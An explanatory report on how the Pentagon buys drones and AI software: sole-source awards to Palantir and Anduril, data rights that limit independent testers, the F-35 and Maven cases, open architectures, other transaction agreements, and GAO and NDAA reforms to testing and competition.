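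A race leads to less testing only if the buyer accepts untested products. All 25 companies in the first drone contest flew during the same few weeks, so a company that skipped its own tests could not compete earlier and risked failing in front of the judges. A single supplier with a tight deadline has the same reason to cut tests, and the Pentagon would have no replacement for it. Carril and colleagues found that the same firm did not perform clearly worse when it had more rivals. This is some evidence against the racing argument, though a $25,000 contract gives firms little reason to race.

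Keeping a second supplier available can be expensive. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, a game theory analysis from a defense think tank, weighed the savings from competition against the cost of paying two companies to develop a weapon and the higher unit costs of splitting the order. It found that some ways of splitting the order led companies to bid higher. For example, a company might see little reason to bid low if the loser still received a large share. The analysis left out operational risk, so it does not show whether a second supplier is worth the money as protection against a bad product.

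### Competing on demonstrated performance

When officials judge companies by how their products perform, poor quality costs a company sales. If the contest penalizes the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model for a share *s* of the quality lost to cost-cutting, the contractor would cut costs until *c*′(*e*) − *s* × *b*′(*e*) = 1. In the numerical example, it would choose a cost-cutting effort of 4 with no contest, about 1.8 if the contest captured half of the lost quality, and 1, the best level for society, if the contest captured all of it. The result would be worse if the contractor could save money in ways that harmed only the qualities the judges did not score.

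The Drone Dominance contest was much closer to this than to a price auction. About 100 service members did all the scoring in the first phase, according to DroneXL. They flew the drones in military-designed missions, and the scores included how usable and practical they found the drones in the field, as reported in UAS Vision's *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*. The program published the results on a leaderboard, so companies and outsiders could also see who had done badly.

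The first phase left out important conditions such as GPS denial, communications jamming and electronic warfare. The organizers planned to add these only in the second phase, after they had ordered drones based on the first. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that they acknowledged the leaderboard was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry," but a snapshot of how the invited companies had performed in particular missions.

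The contest also pushes companies to lower their prices. The Pentagon wants the cost of a drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000 as production grows from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per phase, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Larger production runs may account for much of that reduction. But a company could also cut costs in ways that a short contest does not detect, such as using batteries that deteriorate during a year in storage or letting quality fall by the 10,000th drone. Testers would have to take drones from the production line to detect these problems.

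A contest helps only if the buyer acts on the scores, and the Army did not do so when it gave Ford the antiaircraft gun contract. Even when the best entry wins, it may not be good enough for combat. The drone program planned to order 30,000 drones after its first contest, so the scores mainly determined which companies would share the work. To reject every entry, the Pentagon would have to set a minimum standard and be willing to buy nothing until a company met it.

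## Sole-source awards and the right to inspect what was bought

The Pentagon buys some of its most important AI software without holding a contest, so competition does not discipline the suppliers. These companies also keep their code to themselves. If the software performs badly, the Pentagon may have no other supplier to turn to and no way to find out what went wrong.

### When the law allows a single bidder

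The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to seek full and open competition. The Pentagon may make a sole-source award, meaning one negotiated with a single chosen supplier, under exceptions now in section 3204 of Title 10. It may do so when only one responsible source can meet the need, when the need is unusually urgent, or when the Secretary tells Congress that the public interest requires it. It may also do so to keep a vital supplier in business, to follow an international agreement or another law, or to protect national security secrets. Contracting officers must usually justify the decision in writing and publish the justification, and they may not cite poor planning as a reason.

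The Marine Corps cited urgency to justify its planned purchase of Anduril counter-drone equipment for its amphibious vehicles, according to a notice republished by FedOps. Most of the large awards to Palantir and Anduril rest on the claim that only one source exists. The law makes that claim easier to support for follow-on work on a major system or highly specialized equipment. The Pentagon may treat the original supplier as the only source if switching suppliers would cause unacceptable delays or duplicate costs that competition would not recover.

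Noncompetitive contracts rose from 12.6 percent of federal awards in the first half of 2025 to 14.8 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments since 2024, about half of it without competition.

On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027. His one-page memo praised Palantir for helping the Pentagon and its prime contractors understand delays in munitions production, but gave no legal ground for skipping competition. Because the memo orders funding rather than awarding a contract, officials may be able to spend the money under existing agreements that already have a justification. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s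 new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official said the department routinely issues such memos for many companies, but would not give other examples.

### How one award leads to the next

A company that wins a first contract for data software gains advantages over its rivals. Its engineers connect the product to military databases through interfaces that only they fully understand. The military's data accumulates in the product's own format, and thousands of users learn to use it. Security officials also approve the product for classified networks, an approval that can take a new company many months to get.

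Lock-in grows with use even if the supplier does nothing to encourage it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a replacement would need 200 new data connections at $250,000 each, or $50 million. Retraining 20,000 users would cost another $20 million, security approvals $10 million, and running both systems during the changeover $30 million, for a total of $110 million. If officials want a change to pay for itself within five years, they will keep the existing product even if it is up to $22 million a year worse than its rival in price or quality. With 400 connections, that figure rises to $32 million a year.

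The Army's experience with Vantage, a data platform built by Palantir, fits this pattern. In December 2024, after negotiating only with Palantir, the Army awarded the company $400.7 million to continue the service, according to a notice in SAM Daily (2024). The Army had said that Palantir was the only supplier, had no authorized resellers and held proprietary rights, according to GovCDOIQ's *Army Intends to Sole Source $619M Vantage Army Data Platform to Palantir*.

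If the Pentagon buys the right things at the start of a program, most importantly rights in data and software, it can keep some choice even when a single company owns and manages the whole program. Hooper (2025), who works for a consultancy that helps small businesses sell to the Pentagon, argues in *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants* that sole-source contracting becomes "inevitable" in that situation, which is too strong.

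### Who may look inside

The Pentagon's procurement regulations set default rights according to who paid for development. The two sides can negotiate different terms.

| Type of rights | When they usually apply | What government testers may do | Who else may receive the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Use, copy and change it for any purpose | Anyone |
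| Government-purpose | The government and the company shared the cost | Use, copy and change it for government purposes | Other companies doing government work, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Limited (technical data) | The company paid | Read and copy it inside the government, but not use it for manufacturing | Very few, such as certain support contractors or a firm making emergency repairs |
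| Restricted (software) | The company paid | Run it on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it | Very few, such as certain support contractors |
| Commercial license | The company also offers the product to the public | Whatever the license allows | Whoever the license allows, often nobody |

Government-purpose rights normally become unlimited after five years. No matter who paid to develop a part, the Pentagon also gets broad rights in technical data on its form, fit and function, and in most of the data needed to operate and maintain it.

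These rights cover only what the company delivers. If the Pentagon has unlimited rights in a program's source code but never ordered a copy, its testers have nothing to read. Conversely, a tester might receive a simulator under restricted rights but be unable to send it to a university laboratory for a second opinion.

The government has good reason to accept fewer rights in privately funded products. A company that risked $100 million of its own money would hesitate to sell to the Pentagon if officials could then hand the design to a competitor. Anduril and other venture-backed firms often develop a product before looking for a military buyer. This spares taxpayers the cost of failed projects but leaves the government with the weakest claim to the code.

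Federal law also pushes the Pentagon toward such products by requiring it to prefer commercial ones that meet its needs. In 2016, Palantir used this rule to win a lawsuit against the Army, which had planned to develop an intelligence system without properly considering commercial software. In May 2026, Palantir protested that the Defense Intelligence Agency was refusing to consider a commercial product for its data analytics, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026) records that a Palantir protest against the agency was dismissed, though this may be a different protest. The preference for commercial products can therefore help a newcomer win a market and then make its product harder to inspect.

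Testers can work without all the rights a competitor would need to copy the product. A company could give them logs, a simulator and permission to share their results with the officials who decide, without giving up its source code. Some ordinary commercial licenses forbid customers from publishing performance tests. The Pentagon could buy this access and permission as a special license, probably for much less than full ownership, but it has to ask for them before it depends on the product.

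### What the Pentagon did not buy with the F-35

Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001. At the time, the Pentagon favored making one contractor responsible for a system throughout its life, so it saw little need to buy the detailed technical data that others would use to repair the aircraft. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that this approach had created a "perpetual monopoly" and that the Air Force would not repeat it with its next fighter.

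GAO reported in September 2023 that only about 55 percent of F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions that March. Military repair depots were years behind schedule, more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, and mechanics often lacked the technical data to fix faults themselves. Shortages of spare parts and training also kept aircraft on the ground. Still, a service without repair data must either ask the manufacturer for help or buy the data late, when the manufacturer has little reason to sell it cheaply.

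Independent testing of the F-35 also suffered. Test ranges could not reproduce the dense air defenses that the aircraft might face, so the Pentagon's test office needed a simulator in which real pilots could fly against those defenses. In 2015 the program gave up on a simulator that Lockheed was developing and asked the Navy to build one under government control. The Navy still depended on Lockheed for a software model of the aircraft and its sensors.

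Pilots did not complete the 64 required simulator trials until September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than planned. By then Lockheed had delivered about 1,000 aircraft, most of which the Pentagon had bought before its testers could finish the evaluation that was supposed to inform the production decision. Data rights explain only part of the delay, because the simulator was also technically difficult.

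Testers could depend more on the supplier when they evaluate an autonomous aircraft than when they evaluate an F-35. The Air Force trains its F-35 pilots, but a drone's decisions may come from a neural network that only the supplier can retrain or fully examine.

### Maven's path from research to permanent program

Palantir's Maven Smart System began with a research contract worth up to $91.2 million. The Army awarded it in September 2020 after a broad agency announcement, a general invitation to propose research. Such an invitation legally counts as competition, but companies can propose quite different projects, and there were no finished products yet for the Army to compare.

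By April 2023 the Army wanted licenses for Maven, and Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023) explained why only Palantir could supply them. Palantir had built Maven on its proprietary platform, which was covered by more than 800 patents. Competing systems would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds" of additional data connections, and developing a new system would have taken several years. The five-month order was probably the $13 million award Palantir received on April 28, because the notice in SAM Daily (2023) lists the same contracting officer.

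Army officials looked for alternatives by meeting vendors weekly, reviewing market surveys and searching a Pentagon marketplace for AI products. They may well have been right to conclude that only Palantir could meet the Army's immediate need, since a rival that needed years of work could not have done so. But many of the obstacles to replacing Palantir came from the earlier contract, during which the company tested its product with the military, learned what users wanted and connected the software to their data.

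According to the published justification, which is heavily redacted, the government "does not own any rights to code developed in performance" of the 2020 contract. Under the default rules, it would have had unlimited rights in any code written entirely at its expense, so it either negotiated those rights away or accepted that Palantir had paid for the work. The government kept government-purpose rights in the training data, AI models and code that it supplied and Palantir then modified.

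Under these terms, if the Army gave Palantir a model for recognizing tanks and Palantir improved it, the Army may give the improved model to another company to test. It has no such right to the code that combines the model's output with radar, phone location data and intelligence reports. A mistake in that code could give a commander the wrong target even if the recognition model worked perfectly. The justification mentions "numerous tests and demonstrations" during development, but it does not mention any right for independent testers to examine the platform.

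Because the product was commercial, the Army did not require certified data on Palantir's costs. It judged the price by comparison and its own estimate. The Pentagon has trouble overseeing costs elsewhere too. An August 2026 Department of War memo said that thousands of supplier cost reports were overdue and called for using such reports to assess sole-source contracts.

In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million, initially for five military commands. It is unclear whether other companies had a real chance to compete for it. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, about 14 times the ceiling of the 2020 research contract.

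In March 2026, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defense budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The Pentagon has requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to the system. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the military's main command platform, that "would lock them in for a decade."

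Program-of-record status can also improve oversight. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it would prompt the armed services to organize training and maintenance. Congress can more easily question a program that has its own budget line. But Probasco thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had little structure, and worried the new status might stifle innovation.

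### The Army's agreements with Palantir and Anduril

In July 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts, 15 of them direct and 60 related, into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over 10 years. In March 2026 it did the same with more than 120 purchases from Anduril. That agreement is worth up to $20 billion over five years, with an option for five more. It covers Anduril's hardware and Lattice, its software for connecting sensors and weapons.

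The Army awarded both the Palantir and Anduril contracts without competition, according to records on HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts. Its reasoning was somewhat circular. The Army wrote in a notice reposted by BidNet Direct that only Palantir could "directly provide the full suite of their commercial solutions" with the necessary security approvals. For Anduril, the Army asked whether other companies were interested, received no qualified responses, and concluded that no other vendor could provide Anduril's full range of products, according to HigherGov's *Anduril Enterprise Contract (EC)* (2026).

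If the Army had described its need as "software that combines data from many sensors," several companies might have qualified. The Army defends the agreements as price lists for products that other officials have already chosen, often after a competition. On this view, competition should happen when a program chooses a product, and the Army promised that neither agreement would replace competition for future programs.

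The agreements also have practical advantages. The Army no longer pays reseller fees, and its discounts grow with the amount it buys. Danielle Moyer, executive director of Army Contracting Command, told Defense One (2025) that an agency with several contracts with one vendor may have bought the same thing twice at different prices. The U.S. Army (2026) said that agreeing on terms with Anduril in advance would save weeks of negotiation. One team with a billion-dollar budget can also bargain harder than 75 offices with small budgets, including over access for testers.

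Neither ceiling is a commitment to spend. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the agreement was "just a contract vehicle" with "no money attached to it." The first order, for $87 million, was to make Lattice the command software of the military's counter-drone task force.

But an agreement with no minimum purchase can still favor the supplier that holds it. An official who needs data software can order Palantir's in days or organize a competition that may take a year. Volume discounts can add to this advantage, depending on how they are structured. Suppose the Army buys $520 million worth of Palantir products a year at list price and gets 10 percent off everything once it passes $500 million. It pays $468 million. If it moved $50 million of that work to a rival, it would lose the discount and pay Palantir $470 million for the rest. Even if the rival's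 product were free, the Army would spend $2 million more. If the discount applied only to purchases above $500 million, moving the work would cut the Army's Palantir bill by $48 million, and the rival could compete by charging less than that. The U.S. Army (2025) confirmed that Palantir's discounts depend on volume but did not describe the scale.

It is too early to tell whether the Army is keeping its promise on competition. In June 2026, three months after signing its agreement with Anduril, it chose the company over Lockheed Martin in a competition for the data layer of its command network. But other orders have gone to the agreement holder without competition. HigherGov's records show $64.6 million for Palantir licenses in January and $4.8 million for Lattice integration in May. NASA has also bought Palantir software through the Army's agreement. Ordering more licenses for a product already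 in use may be sensible, but each order makes it harder to switch to another supplier.

The Army said that the Palantir agreement would ensure "consistent Army data rights and open system design." One set of terms would be easier for testers to work with than 75, but the rights it grants could still be weak. The Army has not said publicly which rights it gets or whether it may examine the code. Its announcements of the two agreements do not mention testing.

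The Army also plans to reconsider each agreement every 18 to 24 months, according to the Palantir notice and a similar one for Anduril. The first review of the Palantir agreement should therefore come in the first half of 2027. Officials could use it to demand better test access if they have a credible alternative by then. In 2025, four months before the Palantir deal, the Army canceled plans for a separate $10 billion software development contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025).

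### Buying the aircraft and its software separately

The Air Force has tried to avoid lock-in with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or drone wingmen, by buying the aircraft separately from the mission software, which makes tactical decisions. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, connects the two.

An "open architecture" can be controlled by a company or by the government. The Pentagon described Anduril's Lattice as both "proprietary" and "open-architecture," meaning that other companies can connect to a product that Anduril controls. Anduril could change the connection rules or the price of using them. The government controls the rules in the Air Force's standard, so a software vendor that loses its contract cannot take them away.

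There is some evidence that the arrangement works. Anduril, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI all flew their software on the prototypes in early 2026, and control passed from one company's program to another's in flight, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). The Air Force has the right to order licenses from any of the six software vendors. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the program, told reporters that it also plans a large fly-off among them at the three-year point, when it could replace the primary provider it chooses in 2027.

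The Air Force has less freedom with the aircraft. It invited all five original bidders to compete for production, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but chose the two companies whose prototypes it had funded since 2024. They may have had the best designs, but they also had two more years of government-funded development and a clear advantage in a contest that rewarded fast delivery. The Air Force will not reopen the first batch of at least 150 aircraft to other manufacturers, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). If one aircraft disappoints, the Air Force can shift orders to the other. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the size of each company's orders will depend partly on how well it delivers. Other companies can compete for the second version.

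A shared standard lets testers feed the same simulated situation to three vendors' programs and record every command each one sends to the aircraft. They can then see which program turned toward the wrong target, though perhaps not why. The standard does not by itself give them the source code or training data, but when they are deciding whether to refuse a product, comparing it directly with its rivals may be more useful than having a right to read its code.

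Separate purchases also create more combinations to test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that General Atomics' aircraft has its own flight software, separate from the mission software, for tasks such as takeoff and landing. Each program might work alone but fail in combination, for example if the mission software expects the aircraft to turn faster than it can. Two aircraft and three mission programs make six pairings. Testing each pairing 300 times, enough to support a failure rate below 1 percent if none fails, would take 1,800 trials. Passing control between mission programs in flight adds six possible handovers on each aircraft, counting a switch from Anduril's software to Shield AI's separately from a switch back.

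The standard reduces some of this work. Testers can check once that an aircraft's flight software rejects any command that would overstress the wings, and the result should hold whichever company's program sends the command. They can also run each mission program against a simulated aircraft before using it in flight. But problems such as a slight delay between the two programs may appear only when they run together on the real aircraft. If one company supplied everything, there would be fewer pairings, and that company would be clearly responsible for making the parts work together. Here the Air Force takes on much of that job and needs engineers who can do it.

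After the choice in 2027, the Air Force could save money by testing only the winning software on the two aircraft, which would take 600 trials for each major version. Keeping a second company's software ready would double that number. Without the extra trials, the Air Force could still legally order a replacement for software that failed, but nobody would have recently tested the replacement on its aircraft. The same problem could spread to other programs, since the Air Force released a set of "foundational open architectures" in July 2026.

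## Contract routes that carry fewer checks

Even when several companies could do the work, the Pentagon can choose a contract route with fewer of the usual checks on suppliers. Congress created most of these routes to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but established contractors can use them too.

Cost checks, such as making the supplier disclose what it paid for parts, help the government find out whether a price is fair, while safety checks, such as operational tests, help it find out whether the product works. Dropping a cost check can waste money, but it does not by itself mean that soldiers receive an untested weapon.

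Cost records can still reveal something about safety. If a supplier charges for 4,000 hours of testing and its time sheets show 400, the auditor has found both an overcharge and a reason to distrust the product.

| Route | Who can use it | Main checks it removes | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | Companies whose product resembles something the public buys | Certified cost data, government accounting standards | Cost |
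| Contract of up to $10 million | Any company | Certified cost data | Cost |
| Other transaction agreement | Newcomers, and primes that meet certain conditions | Most procurement rules, most protests by losing bidders | Mainly cost |
| Middle tier of acquisition | Any company | Some program reviews, the automatic operational test requirement | Safety |
| Software pathway | Any software supplier | Some program reviews, the automatic operational test requirement | Safety |

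The middle tier and the software pathway govern how the Pentagon manages a program under any type of contract, so officials can combine them with the other routes.

### Prices without cost records

When a supplier has no competitor, the buyer cannot judge its price by comparing offers. Since 1962, federal law has required many such suppliers to hand over the data behind their price, such as labor costs and vendor quotes, and to certify them. If the data are wrong, the government can lower the price and collect interest, and the supplier may face a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

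Commercial products are exempt because their other customers are supposed to keep the price fair. Before the 1990s, a supplier generally had to show an established price and substantial sales to the public to qualify. In 1994 and 1996, Congress widened the exemption to include products that a company had merely offered for sale, products "of a type" that the public uses, and some products modified for the military.

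The Air Force used the wider definition to buy the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, from Lockheed Martin. In 2004 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the commercial label was unjustified, and the Air Force later switched to a conventional contract. The inspector general also found that the Air Force had accepted 50 of the aircraft for $2.6 billion, although none met the contract's specifications. The Air Force knew about these defects, which the missing cost data did not cause, and still paid nearly the full price.

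The exemption makes more sense for Palantir than for Anduril. Palantir sells a lot to businesses, so the Army can compare its own prices with what they pay, while Anduril has few customers outside defense and security.

The contract value above which suppliers must certify their costs has also risen quickly, from $750,000 in early 2018 to $2 million and then $2.5 million. It is $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Older contracts keep the lower limit. Officials must still decide whether each price is fair, and they may ask for uncertified data. For the largest AI purchases, the commercial exemption matters more than the threshold. The Army's 2023 order for Maven licenses was worth more than even the new limit, but it was exempt as a commercial purchase.

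The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which raised the threshold, also exempts "nontraditional defense contractors" from certified cost data whatever the size of the contract. A company qualifies if it has gone at least a year without working on a contract fully subject to the government's Cost Accounting Standards, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The definition does not depend on size or age, and GAO lists Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca as nontraditional. The act also exempts all contracts below $35 million from the accounting standards, a limit that was previously $2.5 million, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). With fewer contracts under those standards, more companies can count as nontraditional.

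### How a prototype becomes a product

An other transaction agreement does not have to follow federal procurement regulations. The two sides can start with a "blank sheet of paper," as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts it. Congress allowed the Pentagon's advanced research agency to use such agreements in 1989 and later let the whole department use them. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. Most of the increase had come by 2021, when the total was nearly $17 billion, including $3.4 billion for a COVID-19 vaccine.

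About 90 percent of the money from 2021 to 2024 went to prototypes. A prototype agreement can lead to full production without a new competition, as in this hypothetical case:

1. Five companies propose software for tracking drones, and the Army pays one of them $5 million to build a prototype.
2. The agreement provides for production if the prototype succeeds.
3. An Army official decides that it has succeeded. Under Pentagon guidance, that can mean it met its main technical goals or produced an unexpectedly good result.
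4. The Army gives the same company a $500 million production agreement without inviting other offers.

The companies competed for 1 percent of the money, before the Army had seen a finished product. The official could then declare success without an independent operational test. The Army could have learned more by paying several companies to build prototypes and comparing the results. The Space Force did this in 2023, when it hired four teams to develop competing command software for missile-warning satellites.

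Rivals have few ways to challenge other transactions. GAO hears ordinary protests over standard contracts, but it generally considers only whether an agency was entitled to use an other transaction. In 2018 it upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud computing agreement that the Pentagon had first valued at up to $950 million, because the earlier prototype agreement had not provided for production and the prototype was not finished.

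The Army's headset deal with Microsoft was a production agreement of this kind. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion to it and, after problems with both the hardware and the software, was planning a new competition. It could still refuse the product, but only after spending heavily on it.

Of 18 weapons efforts GAO reviewed that had begun with prototype agreements, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for more development and testing before production. Officials said that standard contracts let them see the supplier's costs more clearly. Two efforts planned to use the noncompetitive route, two planned to deliver their systems through prototype agreements alone, and four had not settled on a plan. One of those four was a long-range howitzer. Before the Army had committed to production, the prototype revealed that the gun could not withstand repeated firing,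 and the Army canceled the effort.

The sample covers only Army missiles and artillery, and military satellites, so AI programs may differ. The Pentagon doesn't know how often prototypes lead to production. For fiscal 2023 it told Congress that 48 standard production contracts had followed from prototypes, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts.

An other transaction agreement does not exempt a weapon from the laws on testing. But the government and the supplier negotiate nearly all the terms, including data rights, so testers may get the supplier's simulator or logs only if an official asked for them during negotiations.

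### Why the primes qualify

The Pentagon may sign a prototype agreement if it meets any one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- The companies pay a share of the cost.
- A senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

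Lockheed Martin can therefore qualify by hiring a start-up to supply an important piece of software, or by paying part of the cost itself. From 2021 to 2024, Lockheed, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon (now part of RTX) were among the ten largest recipients and together received $8.2 billion directly, or 13 percent of the total. They may have received more through consortia, the industry groups that distribute about half of the prototype money.

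About 94 percent of the money went to agreements reported to have significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. The Pentagon cannot say how much of that $59 billion reached those contractors rather than staying with a traditional partner.

### Programs outside the automatic test rules

The middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created in 2015, has two versions. In rapid prototyping, a program has five years to demonstrate a new system under operational conditions, and troops may keep using the prototype in the field. In rapid fielding, production must begin within six months and end within five years. A team that wanted to run 300 trials in the six months before production would have to run about 12 a week.

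The legal definition of a major program excludes middle-tier efforts, so the usual ban on full production before an operational test does not automatically apply to them. The Pentagon's test office can still add them to its oversight list, but as of February 2026 it had added only 15 of about 110, according to GAO figures in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but the office has since lost most of its staff.

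The other 95 or so efforts lack a reviewer outside the service that wants the weapon. They may still be tested, since each military service has its own test command, and some prototypes are far from ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that test office staff feared the services could choose the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not identify a case in which a defective weapon had reached troops this way. It suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee middle-tier programs.

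Soldiers could receive an Army air defense missile before the operational test that the law requires for major programs. The Army put the missile on the middle tier in 2023 and hired two companies under prototype agreements. It plans to give two platoons 48 missiles each by March 2028 and to start low-rate production in fiscal 2028. The required test comes only after low-rate production has begun.

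The software pathway, which Congress created in 2019, calls for usable software within about a year and regular updates after that. The law does not treat these efforts as major programs either, and since December 2025 new software programs have been exempt from the initial operational test. Continuous data collection replaces that test. It suits frequently updated software better than one large test, but it will work only if someone independent has time to examine the data.

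### What GAO wants changed

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with the methods of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (virtual models of the product) and ask users for feedback throughout. The policies for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely lacked these practices. The policies for software and urgent purchases included more of them, so some of the fastest routes have better testing rules on paper than the slow route used for major programs.

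Several of GAO's 13 recommendations concern access to what the supplier holds. GAO wants testers to help plan a purchase from the beginning, including how they will get access to the contractor's digital twin.

The Pentagon and the services agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the other, which called for test plans to include a formal process for user feedback, but said it would recommend inviting fleet representatives to test planning meetings. In an August 12, 2026 letter, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not addressed any of the recommendations. GAO also lists all of them as open. But in March the agencies had planned most of the changes for the end of 2026 or 2027, and one set for January 2028, so most were not yet due.

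GAO and the people who want faster procurement largely agree on early and repeated testing. They differ more over how much independent oversight should remain. GAO did not ask for slower testing. It found that programs often blame tests for delays caused by unrealistic plans, and Air Force testers said they had traditionally held back their findings until someone signed the final report.

### The orders of 2025

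In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for programs on the software pathway. In April, President Trump ordered officials to prefer them for defense purchases generally. The orders made little difference at first. The Pentagon recorded 2,069 awards and modifications under such agreements from April to June 2025, compared with 1,979 in the same months of 2024, according to GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*. GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) found that information technology spending through these agreements had stayed steady.

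Hegseth went further in November 2025, when he renamed the buying process the Warfighting Acquisition System. "Portfolio acquisition executives" replaced the officials who had run groups of programs. His memorandum also called for better test facilities, simpler test requirements and less oversight of testing.

Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a serious argument. If soldiers have no defense against drones, another year of testing also puts lives at risk, and a program that fails early may cost only money. But acquisition risk can become operational risk. If the Pentagon saves time by skipping a test that would have revealed a fault, the soldiers who use the weapon bear the risk.

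### What Congress enacted and what it was debating

Most of the acquisition changes in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, affect cost and competition. Besides the new rules on cost data, the act raised an approval limit for sole-source awards from $10 million to $100 million, according to Taft's *FY26 NDAA*. This probably lets lower-ranking officials approve much larger sole-source awards. Officials who choose a noncommercial product must also justify that choice with market research, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*.

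Another provision of the act could help newcomers by discouraging baseless protests from incumbents. An existing supplier can protest when a rival wins its work, and may keep earning money while the dispute delays the new contract. The act directs the Pentagon to let officials withhold up to 5 percent of those earnings, which the supplier forfeits if GAO finds that the protest had no reasonable basis.

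The act cut safety checks mainly by exempting software from the initial operational test. But it also gave the test office's director more authority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA*, and required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

The House bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800, dates from May 13, 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* proposed further changes to other transactions and purchasing thresholds, and a review of the agencies that audit contractors. A committee draft also included a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. The House and Senate still had separate versions in mid-July. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) saw an effort in both versions to limit the Pentagon's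 power over policy.

### The case for looser rules

Reformers argue that slow procurement protects the companies that already know how to deal with it. GAO found in June 2025 that major programs expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable system, up from 10 years in 2019. A start-up with enough cash for two years cannot wait that long. Complying with the rules also costs a small company proportionally more. If a government-approved accounting system costs $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.02 percent for one with $10 billion.

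Both parties accept much of this argument. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, has blamed slow procurement for the failure of small suppliers. The Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* (2025) likewise says that programs take too long and that the delays raise costs. If faster routes bring in capable rivals, the Pentagon can more easily refuse a bad product, which would strengthen safety even if officials saw less of each company's accounts.

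AI companies say that the rules discourage them. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracts, and preferred flexible, negotiated agreements to fixed requirements. However, companies have an interest in asking for fewer rules, and a survey cannot show whether they would deliver better products without those rules.

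GAO's figures on participation are somewhat encouraging. In the four consortia it examined, 80 to 85 percent of members were nontraditional contractors, and they led about 50 to 60 percent of the projects awarded from 2021 to 2023. But a nontraditional contractor may be an old company or a very large one, so these figures do not measure how many were new to defense.

### What open competitions changed

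The best evidence on new suppliers comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which studies an Air Force research program for small businesses. In the program's conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

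Evaluators scored proposals the same way in both kinds of competition, and proposals that scored above a cutoff won. Howell and colleagues compared companies just above the cutoff with similar ones just below it. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before.

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a later Pentagon contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, or 69 percent of the average rate, and its chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points. Conventional awards had neither effect, even though they were worth about $150,000 in the first phase, compared with about $50,000 for open awards. Winning a conventional award did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same program, which Howell and colleagues regard as a form of lock-in.

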